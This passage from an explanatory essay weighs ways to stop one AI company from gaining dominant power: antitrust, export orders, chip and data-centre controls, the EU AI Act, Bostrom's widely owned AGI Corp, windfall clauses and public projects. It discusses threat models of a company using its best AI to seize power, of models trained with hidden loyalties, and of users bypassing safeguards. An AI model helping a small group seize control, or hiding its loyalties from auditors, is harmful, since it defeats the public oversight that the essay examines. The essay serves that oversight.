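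A controller's good intentions could also fade. If the chance of it starting to abuse its power were 5 per cent in each decade, the chance over a century would be about 40 per cent. Nobody could remove the controller the way voters can remove an elected government. The controller might try to prevent such corruption by giving its present values to an AI that would never change them, but this would also preserve any moral mistakes in those values.

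Such mistakes can be hard for the people making them to see. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine that the Victorians or the Romans had made their moral views permanent. Many Romans who thought themselves decent saw little wrong with slavery, so however sincere they were, they would have made their acceptance of it permanent too. A thoughtful ruler might reflect on moral questions more than a divided world does, but would draw on a narrow range of experience. The people best able to point out the ruler's errors would often be those the ruler had harmed, and they would have no way to make the ruler listen.

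## Laws, access rules and ownership that could limit the company

Before a company becomes dominant, governments can sue it, restrict its sales, cut off its chips and electricity, or take it over. All of this takes time, and officials have to know what the company is doing and be willing to act. Restrictions that start late may fail. In Sytsma's simulations, restrictions that began once the leader was five times richer than its rival mostly failed if the leader's technology lead was growing by itself.

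### What governments can already do

American antitrust law lets a company keep a monopoly that it won by making a better product. To break the company up, the government has to prove that the company gained or kept its monopoly by shutting out rivals, for example through exclusive contracts. Proving this takes years. The US government sued Google over internet search in October 2020 and won the main ruling in August 2024. A year later, the judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser. If AI progress were ten times faster than it is today, a five-year case would span 50 years of progress at today's pace. Regulators can challenge a merger before it goes through, but that power doesn't help them against a company that grows without buying its rivals.

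National-security orders work much faster. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain an export licence before giving any foreign person access to its new models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). The department feared that users could bypass the safeguards. Anthropic thought the order rested on a misunderstanding, but *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the company disabled both models for all customers. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Neither side explained what had changed technically, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), and OpenAI accepted a similar request to release its next models first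 to a small group of partners.

Anthropic obeyed an order that it thought mistaken and that cost it sales, which supports the view that a state can overrule a leading AI company. But the order only restricted access by foreigners, so one like it would not stop American staff from using a model to build the next one. A company that kept its best AI to itself would also have no sales of it for the government to suspend. If hospitals, banks and the army all ran on one company's AI, switching it off for three weeks could hurt the country at least as much as the company.

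*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes the powers the US government already uses on weapons makers. The government can place staff in their factories, decide who gets security clearance and limit foreign ownership. Under the Defense Production Act, it can make a company disclose its capabilities and fill government orders first. Weapons makers protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and building factories in important political districts. Bostrom thinks AI companies would be more vulnerable, because they employ few people for their size and the public may blame them for job losses. However, much of the government's power over weapons makers comes from being their main customer, and an AI company that sold to the whole economy would depend less on the government.

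Control over chips would take longer to work but could be very effective. The world's AI computing capacity is growing so fast that even a company that owned every AI chip, but could buy no more, would have a minority of the total within a year. Officials could also refuse permits for data centres or power lines. American voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres in the November 2026 elections, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But a company that cannot build in one place can often build in another that wants the investment.

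Lobbying can also weaken these controls. The chipmaker Nvidia lobbied the Trump administration for months before the administration agreed, in December 2025, to let it sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. A company that dominated the economy could lobby much harder than Nvidia.

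Nationalisation is the most drastic option. President Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months because Congress had not authorised the seizure. A president who wanted to take over an AI company would therefore probably need a new law. The government would also have to compensate the owners and would need the company's staff to stay. If the takeover succeeded, whoever controlled the government would control the AI, which could make a coup easier.

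### The law in late 2026

Most of the AI law in force in late 2026 dealt with safety and disclosure, and little of it would stop one company from becoming too powerful.

The European Union has some of the strongest powers on paper. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order the developer to reduce a serious risk, and withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. At Anthropic's October run rate, 3 per cent would be about $2.4 billion, which a company on its way to dominance might be willing to pay. The rules apply to models on the European market, so they largely don't cover a model that an American company uses only in-house.

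The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Some states have passed their own laws, including one in Illinois that requires outside audits. But in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado rewrote its AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the AI developer xAI and the Justice Department. EPIC, a privacy group, complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements.

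The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, one of its officials confirmed to Reuters in September. Axios reported that the investigation concerns AI safety. The Commission may still find documents useful in an antitrust case.

The main federal measure is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it on 29 September with executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, to have an internal team and an outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and to have an independent board committee oversee the process. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government does not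 appoint a common auditor or require a particular testing method. A company can therefore choose its own auditor, and an auditor who wants to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient.

In early December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January 2027. They "will aim to" have the board committees meet by the same January deadline, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The task force, which Trump created in October and is called the Super Intelligence Force, has told laboratories to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Such reports would help officials learn of a danger early, but a company with something to hide would have little reason to volunteer them.

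Congress, where Democrats won both houses in November, may go further. The most relevant bill is the FRONTIER Act, which began with sponsors from both parties. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, sale or internal use if the model presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". This would close the main gap in the June order, which restricted access by foreigners. The test would still be hard to apply to a company that was gaining power gradually and legally, as in the Apex AI story, where no single step clearly presents an imminent catastrophe.

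The bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to leave stricter state laws in force. Lau and colleagues add that the new version would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models, which is how a runaway lead would begin. But her Republican co-author has not accepted the changes, and the Democrats' 56 Senate seats are too few to end a filibuster or override a veto without Republican votes.

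Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objects to any federal law that would stop states from making new rules for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at the event Keith covered. More broadly, Bostrom thinks nobody can write and revise regulations fast enough to manage very rapid progress. He compares managing it to a military campaign, where commanders must use their own judgement. He suggests regular meetings between the developer and a government task force, or officials who work inside the company. Those officials could react within days, but they would have to understand the AI without relying on the company's explanations.

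### Selling every model and training AI to obey the law

Cotra is interested in two rules that address a single company's power more directly. The first would require an AI company to sell outsiders access to any model it uses internally. The police, the army and rival companies could then use AI as good as the company's own. The company could still earn a great deal from its lead, but it could not secretly keep a far better model for itself.

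If a rule required the company to sell access to every model it used itself, an inspector would have to find out which models it was running, perhaps by accounting for its chips. If customers and declared projects used 700,000 of its million chips, the inspector could ask what the other 300,000 were used for. The rule would also need a price limit, because the company could otherwise charge more than anyone would pay. A short deadline would matter even more, because if the company had three months to put a new model on sale, rapid progress could keep its in-house AI far ahead of what customers could buy.

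Outsiders would also need enough chips. If the company owned 70 per cent of the chips that could run the model, it could run more than twice as many copies as everyone else combined.

The rule is hardest to apply to dangerous models. In June the government made Anthropic restrict access to two models that Cotra's rule would have made it sell to anyone. If both requirements had applied, Anthropic would have had to stop using the models itself. That would remove much of the reason to build AI too dangerous to sell, but it would also prevent the company from using its best model for safety research. One compromise would be to sell only to vetted buyers, much as Washington let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American companies and government agencies before lifting the controls. But whoever chose the buyers would gain a lot of power, and an official might exclude political opponents.

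Cotra's second rule would require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. A model trained this way would refuse an executive's order to break into the army's computers. Internal controls would make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train a model to behave differently. For example, the company could require several people to approve each change to a model's training and keep a record that no single person can alter.

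Cotra says a third party would have to verify compliance with both rules. Auditors checking the second rule would have to search the models for hidden loyalties. The auditors in the White House accord could do some of this work, but the accord gives them no legal right to see anything.

Requiring AI to obey the law would stop only illegal uses of power, even if every model complied. A law-abiding AI could still help the company lobby, buy up chips or write a bill that weakened its regulator. A government could also legalise mass surveillance, and the AI would then have no legal reason to refuse to help. When countries' laws conflict, someone has to decide which ones the AI should follow. The requirement would still remove one of the easiest ways for a small group to seize power, and a company would find it hard to explain publicly why its AI should be willing to break the law.

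### A company with owners all over the world

Bostrom's open global investment model would spread ownership of the leading developer as widely as possible. In its fullest American version, anyone in the world, including foreign governments and pension funds, can buy shares in a public company he calls AGI Corp, though investors from any one country might be limited to 20 per cent. The company follows the laws of its host country, so the United States could ban an unsafe product or halt development until the company met safety standards.

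Every share earns the same profit, but some have more votes. In Bostrom's illustration, a class A share has one vote, a class B share has 10 and a class C share has 1,000. Anyone can buy class A shares. Class B and C shares might be limited to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and founders and other key parties could receive class C shares.

| Class | Shares (invented numbers) | Votes | Share of profits | Share of votes |
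|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 billion | 1 billion | 90.7% | 25% |
| B | 100 million | 1 billion | 9.1% | 25% |
| C | 2 million | 2 billion | 0.2% | 50% |

In this example, ordinary investors get nearly all the profits but have only a quarter of the votes. Class C shareholders could block any decision that needed a majority. How well the model spreads power therefore depends on how many votes the founders keep.

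Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one such company or several. He accepts a single leader because it would have time to pause when its AI reached a dangerous level, and because no competitor would sell a harmful product that it had decided not to make. Governments might help it pull ahead by subsidizing it, letting it buy its rivals and restricting their access to chips. Foreign rivals might race less hard if they owned part of the company and shared its profits. He expects this effect to be small at present and does not think it would persuade America's rivals to give up their own projects.

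The model also includes safeguards against the government seizing the company. AGI Corp might keep data centres in several countries, and foreign governments could hold digital keys to the American ones. For example, 15 countries might each send a regular signal, with the data centres running only if at least six signals arrive. No single country could then shut them down, because at least ten would have to withhold their signals. Wealthy and powerful shareholders would also have a financial reason to oppose a takeover.

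All this protects investors and makes it harder for an American president to use the AI as a personal weapon, but it also weakens the government's power to stop the company if its executives become the danger. Bostrom hopes that a strong company and a strong government would limit each other. That works only while the government can still enforce its laws, and his governance model is meant to discourage some of the actions the government might need to take, such as confiscatory taxes and nationalisation.

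People with little or no wealth would have almost no say. Bostrom acknowledges that each resident of a poorer country would have very little influence, although governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for them. He argues that the realistic alternatives are worse. An American national project, for example, would give no ownership to the 95.8 per cent of the world's population who are not American.

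He supports this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. He estimates a coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide, compared with 0.96 for a project that all Americans own equally. But this comparison does not account for the different share classes. If a few founders held half the votes and the other half were spread like today's share ownership, the coefficient for votes would be about 0.955, almost the same as for the national project. Many people also own shares through funds, whose managers usually cast the votes. Bostrom cites a finding that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street control about a quarter of the votes in large American companies.

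In 2025, Bostrom thought the AI industry already came fairly close to his model. It has since moved closer, because SpaceX and Anthropic now sell shares to the public. A small shareholder gets part of any profits but has hardly any influence over how the company trains its AI.

### Promising to give away very large profits

O'Keefe and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI companies sign a contract now to give away part of any enormous profits they make later. The share rises with the company's profits as a percentage of world output, and it works like income tax, in that each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket. At a world output of $118 trillion, their illustrative brackets would be:

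| Part of the company's annual profit | Percentage of world output | Share given away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $118 billion | Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| $118 billion to $1.18 trillion | 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| $1.18 trillion to $11.8 trillion | 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above $11.8 trillion | Above 10% | 50% |

A company with a profit of $2 trillion would give away $10.6 billion from the second bracket and $164 billion from the third, a total of about $175 billion, or 9 per cent of its profit. With a profit of $20 trillion, it would give away about $6.2 trillion, or 31 per cent.

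Signing costs little today because such profits are unlikely. If a company thought it had a 1 per cent chance of making $2 trillion in a given year, the expected cost for that year would be about $1.7 billion, and signing might earn it goodwill from the public and its staff. A company would have much more to lose by signing once it was close to making such profits, so the best time to ask companies to sign is before anyone knows which of them will win.

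Independent accountants would have to check the company's profits, which it could reduce without losing power. If it spent all its income on AI research, it might report no profit and owe nothing while its lead grew. A company can also be huge without being very profitable. In Goldstein and Salib's imagined economy of 2045, none of the four giant AI companies would make enough profit to owe anything.

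A contract is stronger than a public promise, such as Anthropic's original commitment to pause, because whoever is owed money under it can sue. The company could delay payment for years by disputing how much profit it made or by moving profits to a subsidiary. If it lost in court and still refused to pay, the court would need the government to seize its money or property, and a government that depended on the company's AI and taxes might be unwilling. The clause is therefore easiest to enforce against a company that is very rich but not yet dominant.

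The company could avoid some of this difficulty by handing over shares in advance. The OpenAI Foundation's 26 per cent stake in OpenAI, for example, grows in value with the company, and nobody has to calculate a windfall. But shareholders would still depend on the courts to protect their shares. Neither a windfall payment nor a minority stake would prevent one company from outgrowing the rest of the economy. With an annual profit of $20 trillion, the company would still have almost $14 trillion a year to reinvest.

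### Several developers or one public project

Governments could try to keep several developers at about the same level so that no one company dominates. They could block mergers, limit how many chips one company can buy, or adopt Cotra's rule on selling internal models. They could also fund new competitors or set up a public developer. Goldstein and Salib doubt that this spending would help much, because private investors are already putting large sums into AI and skilled researchers would still be scarce.

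They also point out that some antimonopoly proposals conflict. Regulating AI like a public utility means allowing one company to dominate and then controlling its prices and quality, while funding competitors is meant to prevent dominance. They think utility regulation would be especially harmful in AI, because officials would have to judge which research is promising when even leading experts disagree. In the single-developer scenario, utility regulation would also leave a gap, because a company with controlled prices would earn less from each customer but could still use its best AI to gain political power.

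To keep AI developers at similar levels of capability, governments would need to know how good each developer's internal models were, since public rankings leave these out. They would also have to act before a small gap became a large one. If they succeeded, close competition would leave each developer little time for safety work.

A single public project would not have to race other American developers, so it could spend longer on safety. But a national project modelled on the Manhattan Project would still have foreign rivals, and it could easily escape democratic control. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Vice-President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died.

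An international project would leave fewer countries out. One model is CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries fund and run together. Bostrom thinks such a project would be slow to set up and, with staff from so many countries, would struggle to keep its AI from being stolen. Another model is Intelsat, a satellite consortium created by treaty, in which countries had votes roughly in proportion to how much they invested in the system and used it. The Soviet Union and its allies still built a rival network. An international AI project would also face rivals unless every country capable of competing agreed not to and let inspectors check its data centres.

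The case for one project over several is stronger if the main danger is competing developers releasing unsafe AI, rather than someone using safe AI to take control. Nobody knows which danger is greater, so it matters which choice would be easier to reverse. Governments could merge several developers later if the race became too dangerous. Breaking up a single project would be much harder, because the people in charge of it would have the best AI and could use it to stay in charge.
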